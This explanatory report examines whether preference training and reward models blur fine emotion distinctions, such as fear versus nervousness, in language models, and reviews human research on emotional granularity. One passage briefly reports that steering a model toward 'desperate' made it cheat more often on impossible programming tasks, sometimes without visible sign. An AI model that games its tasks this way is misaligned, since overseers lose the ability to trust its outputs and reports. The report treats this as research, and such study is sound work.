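# Do reward models and preference training blur fine distinctions between emotions in language models?

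## Emotion categories, hidden states and preference training

A large language model is a program that learns from text to predict what text comes next. The versions that people chat with are trained further, partly through preference training, which uses judgements of which of two or more answers is better. Developers usually use those judgements to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a single score. That score has to reflect accuracy, length, tone, tact and whatever else made a rater like the answer. Preference training might therefore blur the differences between similar emotions, so that the trained model treats fear and nervousness, or guilt and regret, as the same.

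A user might write, "The hospital rang. They want me in tomorrow to talk about my scan, and I can't stop thinking about it." The user could be nervous about the appointment, afraid of an illness, or dreading news they already half expect. A nervous person may want to know what happens at such appointments and which questions to bring. A frightened person may want to know what the scan could show and how likely the bad possibilities are. Someone full of dread may want neither, and mostly want help getting through the night. A model that registers only "negative" can still open with sympathy, but that label gives it no basis for choosing among these replies or for asking the user which one fits.

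The harm from blurring two emotions is easier to see when the situations differ more. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, wrote short user messages that evoke an emotion without naming it, and ran them through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the message for "afraid", someone is breaking into the user's apartment and the phone is almost dead. In the message for "nervous", the user has a job interview the next day. Both situations are negative and tense, but only the break-in requires calling the police.

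### Families, dimensions and long lists

Psychologists disagree about how to divide emotions, and language model researchers borrow from several schemes. One scheme is a short list of basic emotions. Paul Ekman named six (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust) and held that people everywhere share them. Robert Plutchik named eight and arranged them in a wheel with the intense forms at the centre and the mild ones at the edge, as *Affective Computing in Serious Games for Physical Rehabilitation* describes.

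Specific emotions are often grouped under basic ones, and each group is called an emotion family. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) sorts more than forty emotions into seven families, with nervousness and horror both under fear. The borders between families are partly a matter of convention: disgust is its own family there, but the psychologist W. Gerrod Parrott counted it as a kind of anger.

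James Russell's circumplex model places every emotion on a plane with two axes, rather than sorting emotions into categories. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Sadness is unpleasant and calm, while fear, nervousness and anger all fall in the unpleasant, activated quarter of the plane. There are no boundaries within a quarter, and *The Confrustion Constellation* describes emotions as shading into one another by imperceptible steps. A language model that tracked only valence and arousal, even perfectly, would easily separate fear from sadness, but it would separate fear from nervousness only by degree. It would also have trouble separating fear from anger, although fear tends to make people back away and anger tends to make them push forward.

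*Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride* sets out the circumplex theorists' reply. They hold that valence and arousal make up the underlying bodily state, and that a specific feeling, such as dread, comes from how a person interprets that state in light of the situation and past experience. If they are right, a model limited to the two dimensions would have the raw state but lack the interpretation, which accounts for most of the difference between the three readings of the hospital message.

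Long lists of specific terms are meant to capture that difference directly. The most relevant list here comes from *GoEmotions* (Demszky and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of English Reddit comments with labels for 27 emotions plus "neutral". The researchers wanted to cover as many emotions and kinds of expression as possible while keeping the list short and leaving out terms that overlapped too much. So the list has fear and nervousness but no dread, and remorse but no separate entries for guilt and regret. A study that relies on these labels cannot test distinctions they leave out. People also don't sharply separate all the emotions on the list, since nervousness and fear are among the labels that tend to go together in raters' choices, according to Google Research's blog post about the dataset, *GoEmotions* (2021).

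The same comments can also have coarser labels. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) uses three levels: the 27 emotions plus neutral, six Ekman-style families plus neutral, and four sentiment classes (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral). A nervous comment is labelled "nervousness" at the finest level, "fear" at the middle level and "negative" at the coarsest. Sofroniew and colleagues use a finer set of 171 emotion words.

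### How developers make a chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of novels, news, conversations and forum posts. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that representing a writer's emotional state probably helps with this task, because a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one. If so, a model would tend to learn emotional distinctions before anyone trains it to be an assistant. This stage produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer a question unless the prompt makes an answer the likely continuation.

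The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example dialogues with good answers and train the model to imitate the assistant's side. For the hospital message, the training data might contain one good reply, and the model would learn to produce something like it. This stage alone could narrow how a model talks about feelings. If most of the example replies open with the same phrase of sympathy, the model will pick up the phrase even if no rater ever preferred it.

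Next comes preference training, in which people or other AI models compare answers to the same prompt. In one version, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. A rater may prefer a reply because it suits dread while the other suits nervousness, but an ordinary comparison records only which reply won. Fine distinctions can still reach the language model if different replies win in different situations, and the extent depends on the mathematics of the reward.

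A released "instruct" or "chat" model has been through both imitation and preference training, and often more. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the full sequence. The base model goes through pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion more, and a stage for long documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The Instruct version then goes through supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer to a maths problem is right.

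Comparing an instruct model with its base model therefore does not isolate preference training. Any difference might come from the example dialogues or from the last round of reinforcement learning. It is much better to compare the model after imitation training with the same model after DPO, which is possible for Olmo 3 because its developers released every stage. However, even Olmo 3's base model has seen some assistant-like text, because its midtraining data include instructions and worked reasoning to prepare it for later stages. DPO also has no separate reward model, so a change at that step would be evidence about preference training but would not show what a reward model would have done.

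Few studies can separate the effect of preference training from that of other tuning. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 at three sizes, which measures the effect of tuning as a whole. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a study of how models judge authorship and truth, compares six base models with their tuned versions and has checkpoints from each stage of tuning for two of them. Iyer and colleagues examine seven instruction-tuned models and no base models, so their results alone can't show that tuning caused a pattern, because the base models might show it too.

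### Hidden states and the tools for studying them

A model splits its input into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position in the text. Laubrock explains that the state at a position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and that the model produces the next word of its answer from the state at the last position after the final layer. Whatever the model encodes about the hospital message can therefore affect the reply only if it reaches that last position.

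Researchers therefore have to choose which token positions to examine. Iyer and colleagues ask the model to identify the emotion in a comment and take the hidden state at the final position, just before the answer. Sofroniew and colleagues average hidden states over the text of a story, starting at its fiftieth token, so their averages reflect the model reading about an emotion rather than preparing to name one. The two methods might give different results even for the same model.

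The most common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from hidden states. A researcher trains it on the hidden states and emotion labels of many comments, then tests it on comments it has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in an easily recoverable form, but the model may not use it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They also advise training a second probe on random labels to see how much of the score comes from the probe's own capacity to fit patterns.

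A probe may also detect something other than what it was trained to find. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may be detecting which word is present. An emotion probe could likewise score well on nervousness because nervous people tend to write "worried" and "interview". When a probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may be in a form that a simple classifier cannot extract.

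Clustering groups hidden states without using emotion labels. The researcher chooses the number of groups, an algorithm puts nearby states together, and the researcher then checks whether the groups match emotions. Clustering can show which differences are large enough to dominate the grouping, but it cannot show that smaller differences are absent, and its results vary with the algorithm and the number of groups. Iyer and colleagues use the term "overcompression" when hidden states group more strongly by broad affect than by the fine labels of a chosen taxonomy. The term is relative to that taxonomy and does not by itself mean that the model has lost anything.

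An emotion vector is a direction in the space of hidden states that represents one emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues had their model write twelve stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion word. They averaged the hidden states for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions to isolate what was specific to that emotion. They then removed directions along which hidden states varied strongly in emotionally neutral text. A model's emotion geometry is the pattern of similarities and distances among such vectors. It can show which emotion concepts lie close together, but it cannot show that the model uses them when it writes. Hollowell adds that the vectors may also have picked up things other than emotion.

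In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs and watches how its behaviour changes. This can show that a direction affects behaviour, but not how, because the added vector may disturb several things at once. The vectors for "afraid" and "nervous" presumably share a good deal, since both emotions are unpleasant and activated, so any effect of steering with one might come entirely from what they share. To show that the model acts on the difference, a researcher has to steer with each separately and find that the effects differ in a way that fits the two emotions.

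### Four meanings of "distinguish"

Saying that a model distinguishes fear from nervousness can mean four things. Iyer and colleagues ask that claims about what a model "represents" specify whether they concern decodable information, the arrangement of hidden states, or causal use. The fourth meaning concerns the words the model writes, which need separate treatment because preference training acts on them most directly.

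The difference between fear and nervousness may be decodable from a model's hidden states. If so, a probe trained on labelled messages would classify the hidden state for a new message about a burglar as "fear" and the one for a new message about an interview as "nervousness".

The difference between fear and nervousness may also organise the representation, so that an algorithm with no access to labels would put frightened messages in one group and nervous ones in another. Even if both emotions fell into a single cluster of tense, unpleasant messages, a probe might still distinguish them.

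The difference may instead change behaviour. If steering with the "afraid" vector made the model ask whether the user is safe right now, and steering with the "nervous" vector made it suggest ways to prepare, the model would be acting on a finer distinction than how unpleasant the emotion is. Simply comparing the replies to the two messages would be weaker evidence, because burglaries and interviews call for different advice regardless of how anyone feels about them.

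Finally, the difference may appear in the wording, as when a reply calls one situation terrifying and the other nerve-racking. Wording is the easiest of the four to observe, but it is a poor guide to the other three. A model might use the same sympathetic phrases with every unhappy user but still tailor its advice, or repeat each user's emotion words but always give the same advice. Iyer and colleagues describe a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, that had to name the emotion in a comment praising someone's "flair". The dataset's label was love, and the model answered "Positive Emotional State". This answer alone doesn't show whether the model recognised love and chose a broader term, failed to find the requested kind of word, or represented the comment only in broad terms.

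*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a toy model that gives the same answer every time, even though the correct answer can be read from its scores. The model scores two labels and outputs the one with the higher score. One label's score is constant. The other's varies exactly with the correct answer but is always lower, so the model never outputs that label. Similarly, a chat model could call every anxious user "nervous" even though its score for "afraid" tracked their fear exactly.

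## Three answers to the question

Work on emotion in language models supports three answers. On the narrowing view, preference training removes emotional distinctions that a model used to make. On the preservation view, a model learns emotion concepts in pretraining and keeps them through tuning, which only changes how it uses them. On the inherited-coarseness view, models sort emotions mainly by valence from the start because people do, so a coarse pattern in a tuned model is not evidence of damage. The argument for each answer combines premises from several papers, and researchers who support one premise may not accept the rest.

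### The narrowing view

1. Raters tend to prefer measured, supportive answers. When they disagree about how emotional an answer should be, neutral wording is the safest choice because few of them dislike it.
2. A reward model gives each answer one score, which cannot show which emotion the answer was right for.
3. Training on that score makes high-scoring wording more common and low-scoring wording rarer, so phrases that suit one emotion give way to phrases that are acceptable for many.
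4. Once a distinction no longer helps a model earn reward, the model gradually stops encoding it.

If all four premises hold, a preference-trained model ends up expressing fewer emotional distinctions than before, and also representing fewer.

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct support in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*. They studied how summaries lose sentiment during preference training and concluded that "affective flattening is a fundamental challenge in aligning LLMs". Their explanation starts with disagreement among raters. One rater may think that answering the hospital message with "That sounds terrifying" shows understanding, while another finds it alarming. Both may find "I'm sorry, waiting for news is hard" acceptable, so it can get a higher average rating. However, they studied only summarisation, and they attribute the flattening less to the reward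 than to a separate part of the training objective, a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Several papers support the premise about a single score. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which proposes judging replies on separate criteria, notes that one number can hide which criterion decided a comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes two ways a reward model can fail. If its internal summary of a reply is too coarse, it represents two different replies identically and gives them the same score. A finer summary doesn't always help, because the combined preferences of many raters can be circular. If they favour reply A over B, B over C, and C over A, no three scores can match all three choices.

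*VIBE* (2026), a benchmark of the emotional tone in which models portray people, groups and events, found that a favourability score tracks valence but leaves out much of arousal and dominance (how powerful or in control something seems). For example, the portrayals of the Khmer Rouge and the Rohingya are both very negative, although the Khmer Rouge carried out mass killings and the Rohingya have been victims of them. A reward that behaved like this score, which is not itself a reward, would also distinguish poorly between fear and anger.

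*Optimization Is Not All You Need* (Hua and Raley, 2026), an essay for a literary studies journal, explains why rare wording might disappear during training. The usual training objective imposes an extremely large penalty on a model for writing something it would never have written before, but almost none for no longer writing something it wrote only occasionally. If few raters reward an unusual way of describing dread, the model can drop it with little penalty. Hua and Raley also argue that "safe" output tends to be emotionally flat.

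The argument is weakest at its last step. If a distinction no longer increases reward, training puts no particular pressure on the model to erase it, especially if other tasks still depend on it. The first three premises would be enough to show that the range of what a model writes narrows, but not that its hidden states change.

A rival explanation is that flat writing comes mainly from the limited range of answers being compared, rather than from what raters like or how a score summarises it. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, used DPO to train models to write with a requested valence and arousal, but the models fell well short of extreme requests because few of the candidate answers were extreme. However, the candidates in their main experiment came from an instruction-tuned model, so earlier preference training may have made them flat.

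### The preservation view

1. Tracking what people feel helps a model predict text, so pretraining teaches it emotional distinctions, including fine ones.
2. The resulting concepts are general. The model uses the same ones for a character in a story, for a user and for the assistant.
3. Tuning teaches the model to write as one character, the assistant. It selects and refines that character from among the many the model can already write, and leaves most of the machinery for writing characters in place.
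4. A tuned model still has to understand users and write fiction, so it continues to need emotion concepts that the assistant itself rarely expresses.

If these premises hold, tuning changes which emotion concepts are active and how the model arranges them, but does not erase them.

Sofroniew and colleagues argue along these lines. They think Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely inherited its emotion vectors from pretraining, because the vectors respond to the emotions of any character. They found that tuning made vectors for restrained emotions, such as "reflective" and "brooding", more active before the assistant's replies, and vectors for outwardly expressive ones, such as "exuberant" and "spiteful", less active. In transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning, the vectors mostly responded when a task called for emotional writing, such as role-play, or when the model was reading about a happy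 or distressing situation. So at least some of the training that shapes the assistant also activates a wide range of emotion concepts.

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, reaches a similar conclusion using texts that contain no emotion words. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a man's photo and a small urn across from it. Probes identified the intended emotion about as well from the hidden states of base models as from those of tuned models, so Keeman calls the emotion signal "a pre-training phenomenon". Tuning did change how the emotions were arranged, but not in the same way in every model family. Keeman connects these results to the Persona Selection Model, a theory that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training selects one of them, which is essentially the third premise above.

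Hollowell adds that base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 share the same broad emotion geometry. Hollowell's earlier *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined a model that had never been tuned and found much of the structure that Sofroniew and colleagues describe.

These studies give better evidence that broad distinctions survive than that fine ones do. Keeman tested eight emotions, including terror, grief and rage, but a model could distinguish all eight and still merge fear with nervousness. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to the base and tuned models, assuming that each vector kept its meaning. That is a reasonable way to study activity, but it doesn't test whether two neighbouring concepts have moved closer together. Hollowell also cites a study by Reichman, Avsian and Heck in which the distances between neighbouring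 emotions were more distorted in tuned models than in base models. Preservation could therefore be the correct answer for fear and grief but not for fear and nervousness.

### The inherited-coarseness view

1. Valence is the largest difference between emotions in the way people talk about them and rate them. Finer differences are smaller, and people often disagree about them.
2. A model that learns to predict human text picks up this structure during pretraining.
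3. Its hidden states would therefore group emotions mainly by valence even if nobody had tuned it.
4. Researchers test models against lists of labels, and some of those labels draw sharper lines than people do. Part of a model's apparent blurring may come from the labels.

If these premises hold, coarse grouping in a tuned model does not by itself show that preference training blurred anything.

Iyer and colleagues provide much of the evidence for this view. Their paper is about overcompression in tuned models, but they do not claim that the models they studied depart from human psychology. They point out that GoEmotions found coarse sentiment groups in the human ratings themselves, and that nervousness was among the labels on which raters agreed least. GoEmotions also tested BERT, an older language model with no preference training, and it did better with coarse labels than with fine ones.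 This is weak evidence, since choosing among fewer labels is easier for any model.

Better evidence comes from language models' embedding tables, which give each token a fixed list of numbers, regardless of context, before the first layer runs. Hollowell built emotion vectors from these tables alone and found that they followed human valence ratings moderately well but arousal ratings only weakly. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a simple word-embedding model might show structure similar to what they found, and they don't consider the prominence of valence surprising.

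However, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* also found emotion families and neighbouring emotions in the embedding table, so the early structure isn't only valence. Even if a model's distinctions between emotions are coarse before tuning, preference training could make them coarser.

### Where the views are compatible

The three views conflict much less once each is tied to a particular meaning of "distinguish". In a single tuned model, dread could still be decodable, as preservation predicts, and the hidden states could form the same coarse clusters as before tuning, as inherited coarseness predicts. The same model's replies could also have become more uniform, as narrowing predicts.

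An emotion concept can affect what a model does without appearing in what it writes. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered a model towards "desperate", it cheated more often on impossible programming tasks, in some cases without any visible sign of desperation in the transcript.

Ishikawa and Ikeda (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, assume that preference training generally stops models from expressing feelings. They trained models to express feelings, using the models' scores of their own answers, and the expression increased. This would fit if the earlier training had suppressed an ability that was still there, but the new training could also have taught the behaviour afresh. Hua and Raley similarly concede, about language in general, that "expressive variance persists as potential".

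Tuning may also narrow some kinds of expression more than others. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed one model through its stages of tuning and found that its fiction became more neutral, with less conflict and surprise, while sadness and warmth stayed comparatively stable after the imitation stage. They list raters' taste for conventional writing and the style of the instruction data as possible causes, but do not choose between them.

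Narrowing still conflicts with the other two answers. It contradicts preservation if it is a claim about what a model encodes, and it competes with inherited coarseness as an explanation for the same coarse clusters.

### Seven points in dispute

1. How finely do people tell emotions apart? If people reliably separate fear from nervousness in short texts, inherited coarseness loses its starting point. If they often can't, narrowing loses its standard of comparison, because a model that merges the two may be doing what its raters do.

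2. Do hidden states keep similar emotions apart? Narrowing, as a claim about encoding, would be in trouble if a probe could separate fear from nervousness in a tuned model as well as in its base model. Preservation would be in trouble if the probe worked only on the base model. The probe would have to be trained on close pairs, since success with terror and grief is compatible with every view.

3. Do models act on fine distinctions, or only on valence and arousal? If steering with "afraid" and with "nervous" had the same effects once their strengths were matched, preservation would be true only of information that the model doesn't use. Different effects that suited the two emotions would count against narrowing as a claim about behaviour. They would also show that coarse clusters are a poor guide to what a model can do.

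4. What does tuning change in the representations? This is the most direct test. If fear and nervousness moved together during preference training but not during imitation training, both preservation and inherited coarseness would be in difficulty as accounts of that pair. If the two were equally close before tuning, narrowing would have nothing to explain inside the model.

5. What follows when many emotions receive the same reward? The narrowing argument assumes that a reward which ignores a distinction will wear it away. If equal rewards instead leave the balance between two replies where it was, the loss has to come from somewhere else, such as unequal rewards or the choice of candidates.

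6. How do reward models score emotional language? Narrowing would lose its main mechanism if reward models reliably preferred the reply suited to fear when the user was afraid and the reply suited to nervousness when the user was nervous. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that they do, since it found reward scores less sensitive to differences among negative words than among positive ones. But the test scored single words as answers to a request for the greatest thing ever, which is a long way from comforting someone.

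7. Do preference-trained models write with a narrower emotional range? If their range were as wide as it was just before preference training, even the modest form of narrowing would fail. If it were narrower, preservation could still be right about the hidden states, and inherited coarseness would need to show that the writing was already that narrow before preference training began.

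## How finely people tell emotions apart

People differ in how precisely they distinguish their own emotions. Psychologists call this precision emotional granularity, or emotion differentiation. After an awkward conversation with a friend, one person may feel only "bad", while another feels guilty. Erbas, Gendron and Fugate (2022) use this example in *The role of emotional granularity in emotional regulation, mental disorders, and well-being* to explain why precision might matter. Someone who recognises the feeling as guilt can ring the friend and apologise, but "bad" doesn't suggest any particular step.

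The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett first described the difference in 1995. According to *The Role of Emotional Granularity in Critical Reflexivity*, she took the word "granularity" from computing and physics, where it means the level of detail in data. In *Knowing what you're feeling and knowing what to do about it*, Barrett, Gross, Christensen and Benvenuto (2001) found that people who distinguished their negative emotions more finely used a wider range of strategies to manage them. Tugade, Fredrickson and Barrett (2004) extended the idea to positive emotions. In their review *Emotional Nuance*, Tan, Wachsmuth and Tugade (2022) note that people with high positive granularity also report coping better with stress. By 2015, when Kashdan, Barrett and McKnight reviewed the work on negative emotions, the claim had broadened to the prediction that people who know exactly what is upsetting them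 are less likely to respond by drinking heavily or lashing out.

Barrett first thought of emotional granularity as skill at putting feelings into precise words. She later concluded that people differ in the emotions themselves, because some brains construct more specific emotions than others, and that words are only part of the explanation. A study of a language model's text can give much more direct evidence about the first idea than about the second.

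### How the index works

To measure how well people distinguish emotions, researchers usually ask them to rate several emotions of the same valence many times, then check whether the ratings rise and fall together. In *Does the Procedure Matter?*, Ecker, Ottenstein and colleagues (2026) analysed three German studies of this kind. Participants rated between eight and fifteen negative emotions, up to eight times a day, for two or three weeks.

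Suppose two people, Ines and Karl, rate fear, anger and guilt from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very strong) on five evenings.

| Day | Ines: fear | Ines: anger | Ines: guilt | Karl: fear | Karl: anger | Karl: guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Friday | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

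Ines and Karl each used every rating from 0 to 4 exactly once per emotion, so their average fear, anger and guilt were identical and only the timing differed. Ines rated all three emotions equally high on each of her two bad days. Karl was mainly afraid on Tuesday, angry on Wednesday and guilty on Thursday.

The standard index is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which statisticians developed to measure agreement between raters. Here the emotions play the part of the raters, and the days play the part of the things they rate. For k emotions, the most common form is:

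ICC = (D − R) / (D + (k − 1) × R)

D is large when some days are worse than others overall. It equals k times the variance of each day's average emotion rating. R is large when the emotions move separately. To calculate it, a researcher subtracts the day's average from each rating, corrects for any emotion that the person always rates higher or lower than the others, squares what is left, and divides the sum of those squares by (n − 1) × (k − 1), where n is the number of days.

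Ines's daily averages are 1, 4, 1, 3 and 1. Their variance is 2, so D is 6. Her squared leftovers add up to 6, and dividing by 4 × 2 gives an R of 0.75. Her ICC is therefore (6 − 0.75) / (6 + 1.5), or 0.70. Karl's daily averages have a variance of only 1, so his D is 3. His leftovers are much larger and give an R of 2.25, so his ICC is (3 − 2.25) / (3 + 4.5), or 0.10. High agreement between the emotions means low granularity, so researchers subtract the ICC from 1, which gives Ines a granularity score of 0.30 and Karl a score of 0.90.

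Other versions of the formula give different scores. One uses the average of the emotions, rather than each single emotion, as the unit of measurement. Its formula, (D − R) / D, raises Ines's ICC to 0.88 and Karl's to 0.25. Another version measures absolute agreement. If someone always rates nervousness one point above fear, the original formula gives perfect agreement because the two never move separately. The absolute version counts the constant gap as a difference, so the person appears somewhat more granular. Ecker and colleagues favour ignoring constant gaps, since the concept concerns whether emotions vary together. When R is larger than D, the ICC is negative. Some researchers then exclude the person, while others set the value to zero and treat it as high granularity.

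A high ICC may also mean that the person's emotions did occur together that week. If Ines got frightening news on Tuesday, quarrelled with her sister about it and regretted what she said, her three ratings of 4 may be precise. To reduce this problem, researchers can show everyone the same material. *Emotion Differentiation and Youth Mental Health* describes a study in which 18 autistic adolescents and 26 others rated 20 negative emotions in response to 20 unpleasant images. The autistic group had lower granularity. They also made fewer piles when participants sorted 20 emotion words, though that difference could more easily be due to chance than the difference in granularity. Sorting words into piles is the closest human equivalent to clustering a model's hidden states, except that participants choose the number of groups.

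The score also depends on which emotions the researcher includes. Across six datasets, people differentiated most between clearly different emotions, such as anger and sadness, and least between related ones, such as anger and irritation. Karl's 0.90 is therefore very weak evidence about whether he would distinguish fear from nervousness. A study would have to ask him about both to find out.

Granularity also varies within a person over time. *Emotional Granularity Increases With Intensive Ambulatory Assessment* reports that it rose during two weeks of frequent ratings. Asking people about their emotions may make them better at telling emotions apart, which makes it harder to treat a single human score as the normal level.

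### What granularity predicts

According to *Emotional Granularity Effects on Event-Related Brain Potentials during Affective Picture Processing*, studies have associated low granularity with more alcohol abuse among young adults, more aggression when people are angry, and diagnoses including major depression, borderline personality disorder and anorexia.

On average, granularity is only weakly associated with behaviour. O'Toole, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Association Between Complexity of Emotion*, reviewed 27 studies of how people's emotional patterns relate to their behaviour in particular situations. Most of the studies measured granularity as a stable trait, and the correlations with adaptive behaviour ranged from 0.06 to 0.15, which corresponds to at most about 2% of the variation between people. Seah and Coifman (2021), in *Emotion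 differentiation and behavioral dysregulation in clinical and nonclinical samples*, pooled studies of harmful responses such as aggression and avoidance, and found that more granular people showed slightly less of this behaviour.

One reply, made in *Negative Emotion Differentiation Attenuates the Within-Person Indirect Effect of Daily Stress*, is that granularity should help mostly when people are under stress, so an average over ordinary days would understate its value. *Changes in emotional granularity under a population-level stressor predict social anxiety*, a study of 140 adolescents during the COVID-19 pandemic, fits this argument. Their negative granularity fell in the acute phase, and those whose granularity fell most later reported more social anxiety and depressive symptoms. However, the drop in granularity may not have caused the symptoms, since having a harder time could lead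 to both.

Ecker and colleagues tested the stress argument more systematically. They identified six decisions researchers make when computing granularity, such as which participants to exclude and which ICC to use, and repeated their analyses with all 192 combinations of reasonable choices. In one dataset, the moods of people with higher granularity suffered less under stress in all 192 versions. In another, the effect was statistically significant in 117 versions. In the third, which they split into two groups, it was significant in two versions for one group and in none for the other.

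The link with depression was no more consistent. The share of versions with a significant correlation in the expected direction ranged from 8% to 95% across datasets. It also differed between two groups in the same dataset, at 95% and 35%, even though both had rated their emotions on the same scale. Ecker and colleagues found no clear reason for this gap. A single published correlation between granularity and depression is weak evidence, because another equally reasonable calculation might have removed it.

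### Overlap with ordinary mood

The index may also mostly repeat simpler facts about a person's mood. In *Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information* (2019), Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues combined 15 studies with 1,777 participants and compared 16 measures of how emotions change over time, including the ICC. Average positive and negative feeling explained the most variation in depressive symptoms and in life satisfaction. Beyond those averages, none of the more complex measures explained more than another 2% of the variation in depressive symptoms or 3% in life satisfaction. For borderline symptoms, the additional variation explained was as high as 7%, but it fell to 2% or less when the researchers also controlled for how much a person's positive and negative feelings varied.

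The last control may be too strict for granularity. Ines and Karl have the same average ratings, and each emotion varies by the same amount in both of them. But Ines's overall negative feeling swings more from day to day, with a standard deviation of 1.4 against Karl's 1.0, because her emotions move together. Controlling for those swings removes part of what the index is supposed to measure. Even so, little of the link with depression was left before the researchers added that control.

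Critics of the 2019 analysis also replied that randomly timed ratings can miss what matters most, such as how quickly a person recovers from an upsetting event, though their examples mainly concern recovery rather than granularity. *Negative Emotion Differentiation Predicts Psychotherapy Outcome* (Lazarus and Fisher, 2021) supports the critics more directly. In that study, 32 people with mood and anxiety disorders rated their emotions four times a day for 30 days before cognitive-behavioural therapy. Those with higher negative granularity reported more improvement in depression and stress, but not in anxiety, even after adjusting for the average and variability of their emotions. The sample is too small to answer the objection, but the result is a reason to run a larger study.

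It's also unclear how much the index reflects what people know about their own feelings. Park, Zhan and Naragon-Gainey (2022) combined correlations from earlier studies and found that granularity was unrelated to emotional clarity, which is how well people say they understand their emotions. People may misjudge their own clarity, or the index may measure something else.

These studies test whether people with higher emotional granularity live better than others. The difference could be small even if everyone could tell fear from nervousness perfectly well, so these results don't show that people can't. For a comparison with language models, the more serious problem is that the index depends heavily on the choice of emotions and the method of calculation.

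### A large vocabulary is a different thing

Vine, Boyd and Pennebaker (2020) found in *Natural emotion vocabularies as windows on distress and well-being* that people who used a wider variety of negative emotion words tended to be more distressed. This is evidence against treating a varied negative emotion vocabulary as a sign of high granularity.

DeLap, Vine, Santee and Starr (2025) measured vocabulary and granularity in the same 241 adolescents, according to Simply Psychology's *Emotion vocabulary, emotion differentiation, and depression among adolescents*. They interviewed the adolescents about stressful events and measured the variety of emotion words in the transcripts. The adolescents also rated their emotions four times a day for a week. Those with larger negative vocabularies had slightly lower negative granularity (a correlation of −0.19). Larger vocabulary and lower granularity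 each predicted more depressive symptoms when the researchers analyzed both together. Positive vocabulary and positive granularity were not significantly related.

DeLap and colleagues suggest that people who know what they feel can say it concisely. Someone who knows they were afraid can say "I was afraid", while someone less sure may try "upset", "anxious", "angry" and "awful" in turn. Alternatively, adolescents with worse events to describe may have had more reason to use negative words. The interviews recorded only the words participants chose to use, and participants may know far more.

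So a tuned model that uses fewer emotion words than its base model has not necessarily become worse at telling emotions apart.

### What people distinguish as a group

*Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (Cowen and Keltner, 2017) examines how many emotions people share names for, using 2,185 short videos chosen to evoke a wide range of feelings. Some participants described their reactions freely, some chose from 34 emotion terms, and others rated their reactions on scales such as valence and arousal. Cowen and Keltner found 27 patterns of response that recurred across separate groups of participants. The emotion terms captured people's reactions better than the scales did.

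The categories blended gradually from anxiety into fear, then into horror and disgust, and many videos fell in between. If fear and nervousness sit on such a gradient, people may agree about the extremes and disagree about the middle. Fear of a burglar in the flat is easy to tell from nervousness about a job interview. The hospital message from the start of this report lies in between, and two careful readers could disagree about it even if both understood the words.

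The number 27 describes patterns in the combined responses of many people and doesn't mean that any one participant reliably distinguished 27 emotions. Averaging removes much of the individual error, so the combined responses can show a fine distinction that most participants make only some of the time.

### How people labelled GoEmotions

GoEmotions, a Reddit dataset used in much of the research on models, applies a similarly fine list of emotions to short texts. Demszky and colleagues collected about 58,000 comments and employed 82 raters, all native English speakers living in India. Three raters read each comment and chose the emotions they were reasonably confident it expressed. When the three had no emotion in common, two more raters read it. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%.

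Demszky and colleagues compared each rater's choices with the average of the other raters' choices and found that agreement depended strongly on the emotion. It was highest for gratitude, admiration and amusement, and lowest for grief and nervousness. Rarity explains only part of this, since fear was fairly rare but had relatively high agreement, while annoyance was common and had relatively low agreement. People can express gratitude outright by writing "thank you", but raters often have to infer nervousness from the situation, and an isolated Reddit comment may not describe enough of it.

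When a model disagrees with the label "nervousness", then, other readers might well have disagreed with it too.

The GoEmotions raters never saw the labels grouped by sentiment, but their ratings still fell into coarse sentiment groups. Emotions that differ mainly in intensity, such as annoyance and anger, were also close together in the ratings.

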